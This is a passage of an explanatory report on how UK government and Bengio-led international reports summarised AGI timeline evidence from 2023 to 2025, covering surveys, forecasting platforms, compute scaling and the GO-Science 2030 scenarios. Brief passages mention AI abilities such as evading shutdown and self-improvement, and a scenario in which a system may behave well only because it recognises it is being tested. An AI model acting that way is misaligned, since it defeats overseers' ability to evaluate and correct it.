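# Government and intergovernmental summaries of AI capability timelines, 2023 to 2025

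## What a timeline estimate is and who wrote the official summaries

Between October 2023 and November 2025, the UK government and an international group of scientists published a series of summaries of the research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), covering its risks and how fast it was improving. The summaries were for ministers and officials, and most came out just before one of the intergovernmental meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

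A *timeline estimate* is a statement of when AI will reach a named capability. It can be a date, a range of dates or a probability by a date, such as "a 50% chance by 2040". A *headline date* is a single year or range for human-level AI that a document presents as one of its main findings. A document can quote many timeline estimates in its body without having a headline date.

### When will AI do what?

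Two people who expect the same developments in AI can still give different dates if they have different capabilities in mind. Timeline estimates are usually for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans on most or all cognitive tasks.

Official definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must match humans at most cognitive tasks or at nearly all of them. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers and officials on scientific evidence, required human-level performance across most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs the international reports that followed. The interim version of the first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), set the bar at all or almost all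 cognitive tasks and added that the term has no universally agreed definition. A system that could do the work of a lawyer and a programmer but failed at long scientific projects might count as AGI under the GO-Science definition but not under Bengio's, and years could pass between the two thresholds. Both definitions cover only cognitive tasks such as planning, reasoning and learning, so someone who expects AGI to do physical work such as plumbing as well will give a later date. "Human-level AI" is a looser name for roughly the same idea.

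The international reports cover *general-purpose AI*, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio called it "a much weaker concept" than AGI. It already exists, so there is no need to estimate when it will arrive. ChatGPT is one example. AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, also qualifies because the tasks can all be in one field. A chess program is *narrow AI*, which is built for one task or a few similar ones.

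Frontier AI has no arrival date either, because the threshold for it rises whenever a developer releases a better model. The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper of October 2023 applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, treated frontier AI as the particularly capable end of general-purpose AI, so the British and international documents cover much the same systems under different names.

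The alternative to estimating when AGI will arrive is to estimate when AI will do a particular task, or kind of task, at a stated level of reliability. Such an estimate is far easier to check afterwards, but a minister learns much less from it about when AI might change the whole economy, so people keep asking the vaguer question about AGI.

### Four kinds of evidence

Anyone summarising the evidence on timelines can draw on surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms, extrapolations of trends, and interviews with experts.

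In a survey, each researcher gives the year by which they think a capability has, for instance, an even chance of arriving, and the organisers report the median and spread of the answers. People have run such surveys since the early 1970s. The UK government's GO-Science team pointed out that the surveys are hard to compare because they use different questions and definitions, and that some have small samples, poor design or selection bias. Selection bias matters a good deal here, since researchers who don't take the question of AGI seriously may not reply.

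A forecasting platform is a website where people post probabilities for a question with fixed rules for deciding the answer, and revise them as news comes in. The site combines the forecasts into one estimated date, which is always available and up to date. But the forecasters are predicting when the written rules will be met, and a system could meet them without being what most people would call AGI. Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes on a question that won't be settled for decades. More broadly, GO-Science objected that quantitative forecasts of any kind can draw on a narrow pool of expertise and leave out factors such as legislation, organisational culture and public acceptance of the technology.

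Extrapolation extends a measured trend to a threshold. The trend may be in computing power or in scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. One example is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement from that October, reported that the best systems had gone from 18 minutes to over 2 hours within a year on a set of software and reasoning tasks, a nearly sevenfold increase. If that growth continued, the horizon would reach a working month (160 hours) a little over two years later, around the start of 2028.

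The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from other sources. The trend may change. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and models sometimes score well because the test questions were in their training data. A system that succeeds half the time is also some way from being reliable enough for an employer to leave it unsupervised for a month.

Interviewees can give reasons as well as dates. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, including university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people who know most about the next models work for the companies building them. Talk of imminent AGI helps those companies attract the investors they need. Independent academics have less of a stake in the answer, but they generally cannot see inside the models. Interviewees chosen for their expertise are also not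 a random sample.

These sources also influence one another. Researchers answering a survey have seen the trend lines, and forecasters on a platform have read the surveys. If all four sources give the same decade, that is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

### Compute, scaling and bottlenecks

Much of the argument about dates is about computing power. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, comparing the prediction with the real word, and adjusting its internal numbers. Training repeats these steps across a vast amount of text, and each repetition requires arithmetic. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and *scaling* means increasing training compute and data to get a more capable model.

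Developers scale because it has worked fairly consistently. Researchers trained many models of different sizes, plotted each model's prediction error against the compute used to train it, and found that the error fell along a smooth curve. These curves, called *scaling laws*, have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. But they are patterns in data, and Bengio noted in the January 2025 report that nothing mathematically guarantees that they hold beyond the range researchers have tested.

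A model's prediction error does not directly measure anything a policymaker cares about. Average scores over many tests improve fairly predictably with scale, but individual abilities do not. Some have seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, though researchers dispute how to interpret those cases. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to estimate roughly how well the next model will predict words, but not whether it will be able to run a laboratory.

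AI progress depends on better training methods as well as more compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. The UK government discussion paper cited research in which better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for the same performance each year, a gain of 2x. In the January 2025 report, Bengio put the gain at about 3x a year but warned that this figure was uncertain. He put the growth of training compute at about 4x a year. Both of his figures date from late 2024.

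Suppose that some capability requires 1,000 times as much compute as went into today's best model, if developers keep today's methods. Suppose also that gains in compute and in efficiency simply multiply, which is a simplification. With compute growing 4x a year and efficiency 3x, developers gain a factor of 12 each year. The wait in years is log(1,000) / log(12), or about 2.8. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

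| Assumption | Yearly gain | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000x needed; compute grows 4x, efficiency 3x | 12x | 2.8 |
| Efficiency grows only 2x | 8x | 3.3 |
| Compute stops growing altogether | 3x | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000x needed instead of 1,000x | 12x | 5.6 |

Whether efficiency grows 2x or 3x a year changes the estimated date by six months. If compute stopped growing, the wait would more than double, which is why the debate about bottlenecks matters. The 1,000 is the most doubtful number. The growth rates at least come from measurements of past models, but no scaling law gives the amount of compute that AGI would take, and some researchers doubt that any amount would be enough with current methods.

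A *bottleneck* is a limit on data, chips, energy or money that could slow scaling. In 2023 the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and the UK government discussion paper warned that keeping up the recent pace past 2030 would probably mean spending hundreds of billions on compute for a single training run. Developers would also need far more good data than they can readily take from the internet. Progress can continue despite a bottleneck, as the third row of the table suggests, because methods can improve even when compute does not grow. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which improves performance on hard problems but is not counted in training compute.

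### The documents and their readers

The UK government published three papers on 25 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley Park summit. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented them as a basis for discussion among the countries attending. The main discussion paper covered the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. A second paper, based partly on intelligence assessments, covered security risks up to 2025. The GO-Science paper, intended to support policymakers, extended furthest, to 2030. It used *scenarios*, descriptions of possible futures against which officials can test a policy, with no claim that any of them will happen. The government added a separate report on the scenarios in April 2025, according to the publication page for its *Frontier AI* (2023).

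At Bletchley, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a shared scientific report. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it and provided a secretariat. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration. The countries and bodies that backed the report nominated an Expert Advisory Panel to comment on drafts, while an independent writing team kept control of the text.

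The first publication was the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the UK government released on 17 May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit a few days later. Seventy-five experts contributed to the report, which was for policymakers. Its publication page offers the executive summary in five languages besides English.

The first full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out on 29 January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. The number of experts had grown to 96, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the bodies nominating panel members. According to the UK government's publication page, the report's purpose is to supply scientific information for policymaking. It covers evidence published before 5 December 2024, nearly two months before its release.

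Bengio came to think that a yearly report was too slow for AI, where two months can matter. He and his colleagues therefore began issuing *Key Updates*, short supplements between full editions, for researchers and the public as well as policymakers. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and is the source of the time-horizon figures above. The second, which the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page dates to 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, so it has less bearing on timelines. Neither was tied to a summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the next full edition, came out in February 2026, in time for the India AI Impact Summit.

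### Summaries, forecasts and policy papers

A forecaster commits to a date or a probability, and events eventually show how good the forecast was. The writer of an evidence summary reports what other people found and how much trust their findings deserve. If AGI arrives in 2029, a forecaster who said 2060 was wrong, but a summary writer who accurately reported in 2024 that experts' estimates ran from a few years to never was not. A summary is flawed if its writer misread the research, left out something important or gave weak evidence too much prominence.

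A policy paper recommends what a government should do. The GO-Science paper states "Nor is this a policy paper", and the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* committed the international reports to neutrality on policy.

A summary is harder to separate from a forecast than from a policy paper. "If recent trends continue, training compute will grow a hundredfold" is a conditional forecast, and a hurried official may well drop the condition. A writer can also imply a forecast through the choice of material. Giving three pages to growing compute and one paragraph to doubts about scaling nudges the reader towards an early date without naming one.

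## The UK Government Office for Science paper of October 2023

The GO-Science paper has 132 numbered paragraphs, and all its estimates of when human-level AI might arrive are in paragraph 33. The executive summary includes none of them. In it, GO-Science mentioned that debate had intensified over whether and when AGI might arrive, then turned to the risks of particular capabilities.

GO-Science did its interviews and desk research in about six months, and thanked the experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines". It acknowledged 50 people, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor, and noted that the paper doesn't necessarily reflect their views. Many of the references are preprints, posted before peer review. GO-Science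 also said the paper wasn't a statement of government policy, so ministers could publish its dates without endorsing them.

### The dates in paragraph 33

Paragraph 33 contains four estimates:

- Surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some year between 2040 and 2068.
- Some public surveys and prediction platforms had AGI arriving "much sooner", with no year attached.
- The experts GO-Science spoke to gave dates for an initial AGI that ran from 2025 to 2070, and some answered never.
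- Several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2028 and 2033.

A range like 2025 to 2070 can illustrate how uncertain experts were, but it shows almost nothing about what a typical expert thought. One answer of 2025 and one of 2070 would produce it even if everyone else had agreed on 2045. GO-Science gave no median and did not count the people who answered never. In a note, it made "no claim of a statistically representative sample" and offered the range as an illustration of experts' uncertainty.

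The laboratory staff may also have disagreed with the survey respondents less than it appears. The staff said AGI was possible within ten years, while the respondents gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 50% chance by 2055 could truthfully give both answers.

### Where 2040 and 2068 come from

GO-Science gave no references for the survey range, but it listed its surveys earlier, in paragraph 21. Apart from a 1970s poll, the surveys on that list date from 2011 to 2022, so these are almost certainly the ones behind the range.

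The low end matches a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people to estimate the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040.

The high end matches a survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). The survey asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of these tasks within 50 years, by 2068.

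The other surveys fall in between. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the date for that 50% chance had moved only slightly.

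| Survey and year of the answers | Respondents | What AI has to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Reach human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | All tasks, better than humans | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
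| Grace, 2022 | 734 | As in 2016 | 2059 |

Much of the 28-year spread probably comes from differences in the questions. "Most professions" is a far easier target than 99% of paid tasks. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of tasks in the same survey, the median fell from 50 years (2068) to 25 years (2043) for a collection of specialised systems, and to 32.5 years (about 2050) for a single broadly capable one. GO-Science's own definition of AGI, which only requires a system to do most cognitive tasks, looks closer to the easier targets.

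Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's sample, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field whose members think AI research should aim directly at AGI. Their median date was 2040, while the other three groups, including the 100 most-cited authors in AI, had medians between 2048 and 2050. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two mainstream AI conferences.

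Both ends of GO-Science's range come from fairly small samples, and the low end depends heavily on attendees of one conference. The two largest surveys on the list gave 2061 and 2059, so GO-Science could reasonably have written that the largest surveys of machine learning researchers pointed to about 2060.

It could also have justified a much wider range. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when AI would be able to automate all human jobs, which sounds much the same as outperforming humans in all tasks. The median answer was 120 years, or about 2136, instead of 45 years. Grace left the equivalent question out of the 2022 figure and acknowledged that this biased it. Nobody has a good explanation for why such similar questions get answers 75 years apart, and the gap makes it hard to treat either date as a settled belief.

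GO-Science also attributed the answer "never" only to the experts it interviewed, although some survey respondents had given it too. Seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for the 50% point, and the published median excludes them. In the 2018 survey, 15 of 164 people gave answers that amounted to "never" for 99% of tasks.

The list omits one relevant survey, a 2019 survey reported in Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and includes the 2018 survey twice under different numbers. The 2019 survey included people from the 2016 one. Its overall forecasts for human-level AI were much the same as in 2016, though among people who answered both surveys the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 one. Respondents are probably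 not working out the date for human-level AI from their views on particular tasks, since the date for a hard creative task became much earlier while the overall date stayed about the same or became later.

### What "much sooner" meant

GO-Science took the public's view from *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), a March 2023 poll of 2,003 UK adults. The median respondent expected AGI between 2030 and 2039. That range is well before 2068 but ends only a year before the expert survey range begins, so "much sooner" overstates the gap between the public and the more optimistic experts.

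The poll is also weak evidence about AGI as GO-Science defined it. 21% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and 49% thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, a requirement that is not in any official definition. AI Impacts found similar problems in American polls, where the public expected to wait only about five years, but the answers depended heavily on how pollsters framed the question.

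GO-Science cited a single Metaculus question as its reference for prediction platforms, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It gave no figure from the question, and the estimate on the page changes constantly, so readers who follow the reference now see a different number from the one officials saw in October 2023. The nearest dated record is the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which reported in July 2023 that the estimate was January 2026.

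GO-Science presented a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI as a forecast of AGI, which is a higher bar. Metaculus has a separate question for the first "general AI" system, and in late October 2025 its forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033. An official comparing "much sooner" with 2040 to 2068 was therefore comparing forecasts of different things. Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters and researchers would have gone away if GO-Science had used the harder question.

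### Forecasts without their figures

Paragraph 20 covers quantitative forecasting, which GO-Science called "a limited tool". It only cites three recent forecasts. Finnveden extrapolated the benchmark scores of language models, Davidson used a compute-based model to study how quickly AI would advance, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that there was less than a 1% chance of AGI transforming the economy by 2043. The paper gives no figures from the first two forecasts, and the third's 1% figure appears only in its title in the reference list.

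These omissions were on both sides, so they did not obviously push the paper towards early or late dates, but they did hide how deep the disagreement was. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while the sceptical paper put the chance of a related development by 2043 below 1%. Different definitions account for part of that gap, but a policymaker would have learned more from the two figures together than from a range of survey medians.

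One of GO-Science's weaker reasons for distrusting such numbers was that a quantitative forecast requires assumptions about the future. An interviewee who answers "2035" also makes assumptions, but a forecaster has to write them down, where other people can criticise them.

GO-Science objects that forecasts leave out laws, organisational culture and public acceptance. This is a serious problem for predictions of when AI will change the economy. It matters less for predictions of when AI will become capable of something, because most of these factors affect how quickly people use a technology. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when automation would be feasible. The objection still partly applies to capability forecasts, because regulation could slow development itself.

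GO-Science wrote that quantitative forecasts often underestimate or overestimate technological progress. Errors in both directions are a reason to widen the forecast range, but not to move its midpoint later. Recent forecasts had mostly underestimated progress. According to the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the security paper published the same day, progress in generative AI since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations". The discussion paper also reported progress well beyond expert predictions in many areas, with shortfalls in others. GO-Science did not use this record when it discussed how far to trust the dates.

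### How bad are the surveys?

GO-Science's criticisms of surveys, in paragraph 21, are better supported. The table above shows that the surveys asked incompatible questions, as GO-Science says. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) made the same point about the 2019 survey, whose organisers had reworded so many questions that much of the data was not directly comparable. Small samples are a problem for the surveys of 2011 to 2013 and of 2018, but less of a problem for those with several hundred respondents.

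Selection bias is harder to judge. In a footnote, the UK government's discussion paper gave response rates of 20% for the 2016 and 2019 surveys and 17% for 2022. The researchers behind the first two compared people who answered with people who didn't and found no significant bias, though they could only check characteristics they had measured. The characteristic that matters most here is interest in AGI, which is difficult to measure in people who never reply.

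GO-Science barely touched on the strongest objection to surveys, which is that there is little evidence that AI researchers are good at forecasting AI progress. The oldest survey on its list is Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom summarised. About 17% of the answers put adult human-level intelligence roughly 20 years away, in the early 1990s. Another 25% put it more than 50 years away, which has proved more accurate. Forecasts of narrower milestones can be checked sooner, but they are also difficult to score. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk essay that graded one survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, described deciding when AI first achieved something as hard and subjective.

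### Who expects AGI soon, and why

GO-Science warned in paragraphs 31 and 32 that many of the experts who claimed AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. GO-Science judged it "highly likely" that this interest influenced what industry figures said in public and in private. It gave no references for this.

In the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues checked whether respondents' dates varied with their job, region, gender and conference. The dates differed significantly by conference but not by job, even though the job categories included company founders and executives, who presumably had the most to gain from optimism. This is a weak test, since few of those people can have worked at what are now frontier laboratories and the sums of money were much smaller then. Causation might also run the other way, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

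Unequal access makes the problem worse. GO-Science noted in paragraph 31 that independent experts generally can't see how the current models work. The best-informed people are therefore those with the strongest incentive to exaggerate. A government that discounts their estimates for bias also loses some of their information, and nobody outside can tell how much.

GO-Science did not identify the "several at Frontier laboratories" who gave the 5-to-10-year estimate, but it may largely be the view from one company. Of the 50 people in the acknowledgements, nine worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and seven of those nine were at Google DeepMind.

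### Capabilities instead of AGI

After reporting these dates, GO-Science argued in paragraph 36 that AGI might be the wrong thing to focus on, because a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it. A future model that far exceeded humans at some tasks but lagged behind at others would not count as AGI, but it could still be dangerous. This is why the paper is mostly about capabilities, and probably why its executive summary has no dates.

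For many risks the argument is right. A model that finds software vulnerabilities better than any human is a problem for the National Cyber Security Centre whatever else it can do. The argument works less well where the risk comes from the breadth of a system's abilities. An accountant can move on to the other parts of the job if AI can do one of them, but the employer may not need the accountant if AI can do them all. GO-Science's own list of abilities that could raise the chance of an existential threat includes autonomy, evading shutdown, self-improvement and cooperating with other AI systems. A system with all of these would be well on the way to meeting most definitions of AGI.

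GO-Science named the improvements that future systems would need, including better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy, but wrote that it was not clear which capabilities would arrive or when. It considered these capabilities necessary for most definitions of AGI, so anyone who expects AGI by 2035 under one of those definitions must also expect each of these capabilities by then.

### Two routes to AGI and four ways to stall

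GO-Science found that the spread of dates reflected two broad views of how today's systems might lead to AGI. Some experts thought more compute, data and funding would keep producing breakthroughs with the existing architecture, the basic design of the neural network. Others thought scaling was bound to hit limits, and that developers would need significant advances in architecture, algorithms and hardware to keep up the pace. Some were in between. GO-Science did not report how many held each view.

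This disagreement explains much of the variation in the dates. People who think scaling is enough can estimate a year by projecting the growth of compute and guessing how much AGI needs. Those who think a new idea is necessary have no trend to extend, since the idea might come next year or in 2070.

GO-Science then listed four developments, one of which would probably have to happen for the current approach to falter:

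1. **Compute runs short, even at the frontier laboratories.** GO-Science expected the next models to use about ten times as much compute as the current ones. A concentrated and fragile supply chain produces the chips.
2. **Scaling laws level off.** More compute and data would then stop yielding the expected gains in performance.
3. **High-quality training data runs out.** One estimate that GO-Science cited had demand for good text overtaking supply by 2026. Developers could turn to images, audio and *synthetic data*, which AI generates for training, but models that learn from AI-written text can pick up its mistakes.
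4. **Adoption is slower or lower than expected.** GO-Science did not spell out the mechanism. Presumably fewer customers would mean less revenue, less user data and less investment in the next training run.

The experts did not expect compute or data to hold back the very next generation, so these were concerns for the later 2020s.

The list omits the possibility that models keep getting better at predicting text, which is what scaling laws describe, without improving at planning or reliability. None of the four conditions would then be present, but AGI would be no closer. Some people who held the second view probably had something like this in mind, since GO-Science reported an ongoing dispute over whether models reason or match patterns in their training data.

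### Words with numbers attached

At the end of the paper, GO-Science printed the *probability yardstick*, a scale from the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment that assigns a percentage range to each of seven verbal terms. The scale exists because people interpret words like "likely" very differently. Annex B includes the same scale. The table gives examples of claims each paper made using the terms.

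| Term | Probability | GO-Science paper | Annex B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | — | — |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | AI poses an existential threat (the view of "many experts") | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | The debate on existential risk ends soon | The pace of development slows before 2025; AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
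| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | — | Generative AI speeds up work on technologies such as quantum computing by 2025 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | A few more large companies enter the frontier market within 18 months | Physical security risks rise |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | A select few companies do the frontier development in the near future | Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
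| Almost certain | 95–100% | Frontier models get more capable over the next few years | Developers release larger, better language models |

GO-Science's most confident claim about progress was conditional on developers continuing to get the data, compute, funding and skills they needed. It is a safe prediction because almost any improvement would satisfy it.

Paragraph 33 contains none of the yardstick's terms. GO-Science wrote that AGI was "not inevitable" and highly uncertain, and gave no probability of its own for AGI by any year. Printing the scale could mislead readers. Laboratory staff considered AGI "a possibility" within 5 to 10 years, and an official who looked up "possibility" on the scale would find "realistic possibility", at 40–50%, which may be far more than the staff meant.

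The entry on existential risk has a similar problem. According to the executive summary, many experts consider such a threat "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the scale. The body describes the same view as a "very low likelihood", which is an odd description of a chance that high of human extinction or the collapse of society. GO-Science was probably using "highly unlikely" in its everyday sense.

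Annex B was more disciplined, mainly because its scope was narrower. It stopped at 2025 because rapid progress, disagreement over how to measure AI performance and the breadth of the technology's uses made its security implications hard to assess. It gave probabilities for developments with a deadline, which readers could check within two years. It gave no date for AGI and noted that experts disagreed on whether generative AI was even a step towards it. For longer horizons, GO-Science used five scenarios for 2030, without probabilities.

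### The same surveys in the discussion paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the main discussion paper and used a more demanding target than GO-Science's AGI, namely highly autonomous AI agents that could do most economically valuable work better than human experts. DSIT reported that several leading companies believed they might build such systems "this decade", while many researchers, "if not most", did not expect AI to match human performance in general within twenty years.

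DSIT gave more weight than GO-Science to the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. AI was already helping researchers write code and produce training data. If it took over more of their work, very capable systems could arrive before the dates estimated from trends or surveys, leaving governments less time to prepare. GO-Science mentioned self-improvement as a capability but did not include it among its reasons for doubting those dates.

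DSIT's warning about the cost of scaling past 2030 is based on a calculation in a footnote. It starts from a reported $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4 and assumes that spending triples every year for seven years. The footnote gives the result as $150 billion, but 50 million × 3⁷ is about $109 billion. The error makes little difference, because another year of tripling brings the cost above $300 billion. The calculation still shows how quickly scaling compute becomes unaffordable if algorithms don't improve.

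The two papers, published on the same day, used the surveys differently. GO-Science reported the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, giving a range of 2040 to 2068. DSIT reported in its discussion paper that in some surveys the median respondent saw more than a 10% chance by 2035, and that some forecasts based on computing costs and research inputs came to a similar conclusion. Two of DSIT's three surveys, those of 2016 and 2022, were also on GO-Science's list, so the papers' different dates came partly from the same researchers' answers.

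Both are accurate, but they suit different decisions. A 10% chance of something very disruptive within twelve years is enough to justify preparing for it, while the 50% date is more useful to someone asking what to expect. GO-Science's readers were supposed to be testing policies against uncertain futures, so the earlier, less likely dates were arguably more important to them. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 2022 as the date for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, but GO-Science reported only the 2040 date.

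## The Government Office for Science scenarios for 2030

GO-Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, so that officials could test policies without first settling when AGI would arrive. Each scenario assumes a level of AI capability in that year, rather than estimating when AI will reach it, and the reader works out what would follow for jobs, crime or public services.

*A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, published by GO-Science, depicts the future as a "cone of uncertainty". If the cone's length represents time and its height represents AI capability, a forecaster estimates when capability will reach the horizontal line that marks AGI. A scenario writer describes a few possible levels of capability in 2030, which are points on a vertical cut through the cone. If both attached probabilities, they would give the same information, because the chance that AGI arrives by 2030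 is the chance that capability in 2030 is at AGI level or higher. GO-Science attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so nobody can convert them into a timeline estimate.

### How GO-Science chose five futures

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed in 2023, and GO-Science worked fast because it wanted the results for the Bletchley summit. The fullest account of the method is in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It had four steps:

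1. From workshops and desk research, GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*: capability, access to AI, safety, how much people use it, and the geopolitical context.
2. For each of the five, it wrote down two extreme outcomes for 2030. Capability ran from gradual improvement in systems that respond when prompted to an "initial AGI" that sets its own goals and improves itself.
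3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science removed the implausible ones to get a shortlist of 13, and experts voted to help pick the final five.
4. GO-Science wrote a story for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, which brought back the outcomes between the extremes.

The third step used *general morphological analysis*, a way of sorting combinations of variables by whether they could plausibly occur together. People compare outcomes two at a time instead of judging 32 whole futures. Five uncertainties make ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 comparisons. Rejecting one combination removes up to eight of the 32 futures.

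The experts thought high capability fitted best with weak safety, little cooperation between countries and a few companies controlling access. They thought low capability fitted best with weak safety and open access. The final five scenarios don't follow these pairings closely. "AI Disappoints" has the lowest capability, but its access is tightly controlled and its safety is fairly good. GO-Science wanted a diverse and interesting set, which probably favoured unusual combinations.

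GO-Science deliberately left new UK government policies out of the scenarios because officials would add their own to test them. It also left out any largely benign future. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would take government action, so a benign scenario would have assumed that the policies officials wanted to test had worked. These omissions make sense for a testing tool, but they mean that the five scenarios don't cover the full range of what might happen. GO-Science called it "implausible" that the UK government would do nothing before 2030.

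### From "AI Disappoints" to a claim of AGI

| 2023 scenario | Capability score | The most advanced AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Makes factual mistakes, struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close human oversight |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Makes long, high-quality videos, clones voices and writes text that nobody can identify as AI-generated |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Fairly narrow systems automate work in many fields, including physical work through robots and self-driving vehicles |
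| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Open-source agents, built from several narrow systems, carry out long and complex tasks on their own |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | One system does almost any task without specific training, and its developer calls it AGI |

In the Knife Edge scenario, a big technology company launches its "AGI" as 2030 approaches. Many people are sceptical, but the evidence seems to support the company's claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, and it may be capable of rapid self-improvement. It has passed the agreed safety checks, though evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that they are testing it. GO-Science called it an "AGI-like system" and didn't settle whether it was AGI, so ministers in the scenario would still face today's argument over how to define the term.

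The scenario depends on a major architectural breakthrough in 2025 as well as more compute and data. GO-Science therefore didn't have to choose between experts who thought scaling was enough to reach AGI and those who thought new ideas were needed.

### Is AGI one chance in five?

One of the five scenarios includes a claim of AGI and two have the top capability score, but these fractions are no basis for putting the probability of AGI at 20% or 40%. If the experts had preferred another of the 13 scenarios on the shortlist, the fractions might have changed without any change in the prospects for AI.

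The Knife Edge scenario, taken literally, has a probability close to zero, because every detail would have to come true, including the government introducing no new policy for years. AGI by 2030 is more likely, since it could also arrive in many other circumstances, such as with worse safety or in a government laboratory.

GO-Science called a scenario "plausible" if the experts it spoke to generally felt it could happen. It kept a separate list of wildcards, which it considered "possible, but not likely" by 2030. One of these was superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. GO-Science evidently didn't think AGI by 2030 belonged on that list, but leaving it off is far from calling it likely.

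GO-Science reported that some experts thought "such outcomes" as those in the Knife Edge scenario were implausible by 2030, while others found the scenario plausible enough to be worth planning for. The remark comes just after a warning about catastrophe, so the first group may have doubted the catastrophe rather than the AGI. GO-Science didn't say how many experts held each view.

The Government Office for Science also had a research company, Thinks, ask 32 members of the public about the scenarios. They had mixed views on whether the Knife Edge scenario was plausible. They found Unpredictable Advanced AI more believable, and some thought it was already starting to happen. They liked AI Disappoints best. These responses are useful evidence about public worries, but not about when AGI will arrive.

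A reader can safely conclude only that some experts in 2023 wouldn't rule out AGI by 2030. GO-Science's interviews, in which the earliest date given was 2025, had already shown this.

### Publication in April 2025

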